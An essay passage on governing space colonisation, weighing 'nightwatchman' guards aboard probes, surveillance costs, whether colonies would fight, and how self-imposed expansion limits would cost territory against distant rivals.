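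Another danger is that every nightwatchman might share the same flaw. Using different designs would reduce this risk but increase the chance that at least one design was faulty. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. The chance that every nightwatchman is flawed is 1% if they all share one design, while the chance that at least one design is flawed rises to about 63% if there are 100. Variety therefore protects well against flaws that harm only the colonies that have them, but it makes things worse if a single unguarded colony can destroy everyone.

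The guards would also need extensive surveillance, probably of every large industrial site. Forethought accepts that this would make the future worse for people who value privacy or self-government, and that no government today should have such power. Its support depends on strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code, and it would probably oppose the idea without them.

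That condition will be very hard to meet. Nobody could test a guard for a million years before launching it, and colonists couldn't remove one that went wrong. Together, the guards would also be a singleton under Bostrom's definition, with most of the dangers of any other authority that no one can challenge.

Even perfect guards would protect only some costly values. A slow-growing colony would keep its star, and locusts couldn't take all the unclaimed resources. But people inside a colony could still compete away their leisure or their care for the weak, because the code wouldn't stop them.

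### Would colonies fight one another?

The case for guards would be stronger if colonies were likely to attack one another. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that such attacks are likely. As people spread through space, Torres expects them to become many species with their own religions and political systems. With no common government, these species would fight or live in constant fear of attack, and enormous suffering would follow. Torres therefore questions whether people should colonise space.

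Ćirković replies that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage. An invader would have to send its forces across light years with poor information about what awaited them, while the defenders could concentrate theirs at home. Like Sandberg, he adds that defenders could destroy whatever the invader had come for. An invader who wanted resources would do better to take some of the billions of undefended stars, and one who wanted converts could send messages, which would take far fewer resources than sending an army.

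He is also sceptical of weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Pulling all the stars of the Milky Way apart would take more energy than 3,000 suns would release if their mass were converted entirely into energy. It would also take at least 10 million years, which would give the enemy plenty of time to prepare.

These arguments about logistics are much better than Ćirković's argument about motives. He expects future beings to leave aggression behind because it came from natural selection, which will no longer shape them. But selection doesn't require genes, and it would also act on machines that copied themselves at different rates. Ćirković seems to accept this elsewhere, when he argues that a machine devoted to building spaceships would outcompete one devoted to making paperclips and fill the universe with its values. He means this as reassurance that there will be fewer strange species than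 Torres fears, but a machine devoted only to building spaceships closely resembles one of Carlsmith's locusts.

A strong defence would also make enforcement harder, because it would protect guilty colonies as well as innocent ones. If no fleet can conquer a settled star, outsiders cannot rescue the people its rulers are torturing. Defence also doesn't prevent a race for unsettled stars. Forethought can therefore accept most of Ćirković's claims about war and still want a guard on board from the start.

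### Rivals who never agreed

In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed to divide newly discovered lands outside Europe along a line through the Atlantic. France and England never accepted the division, and both later founded colonies on Spain's side of the line. Any agreement about space could fail the same way. A country that refused to put nightwatchmen on its probes could settle all the territory the others were still discussing, so the agreement would have to bind every country and company able to launch probes.

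There may not be much time to reach an agreement on limits. William MacAskill warns in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could grab unclaimed resources inside the solar system. It might then be too powerful for anyone to make it sign.

An agreement signed before settlers depart could not include aliens. Hanson expects humanity's descendants to meet an expanding alien civilisation in roughly a billion years, if they last that long, and he warns that a civilisation that had banned its own expansion would be at a great disadvantage. Ćirković adds that if humans stay at home, some later species may take the galaxy instead, with values that could be better or worse than ours.

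Milder limits would sacrifice far less territory. Suppose two civilisations start a billion light years apart and expand towards each other at 99% of the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, each covers 500 million light years before they meet. The next table shows how far one would get if it alone limited itself.

| Limit | Distance covered (million light years) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
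| None | 500 | – |
| Wait a million years before leaving | 499.5 | 0.1% |
| Top speed of 90% of the speed of light | 476 | 5% |
| Wait 100 million years before leaving | 450.5 | 10% |
| Never leave | 0 | 100% |

If the only rivals are that far away, people could spend a million years choosing the nightwatchmen's rules and lose almost nothing. They would have reason to hurry only if they had much closer rivals.

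Nightwatchmen couldn't restrain aliens, because alien ships wouldn't carry them. They could still protect slack inside human territory if its borders held. Ćirković thinks defenders would usually win unless there were a huge gap in technology. He considers such a gap possible between humans and aliens but very unlikely between two human groups. A code that banned the colonists' most dangerous research might widen that gap, and it wouldn't stop aliens from triggering vacuum decay.
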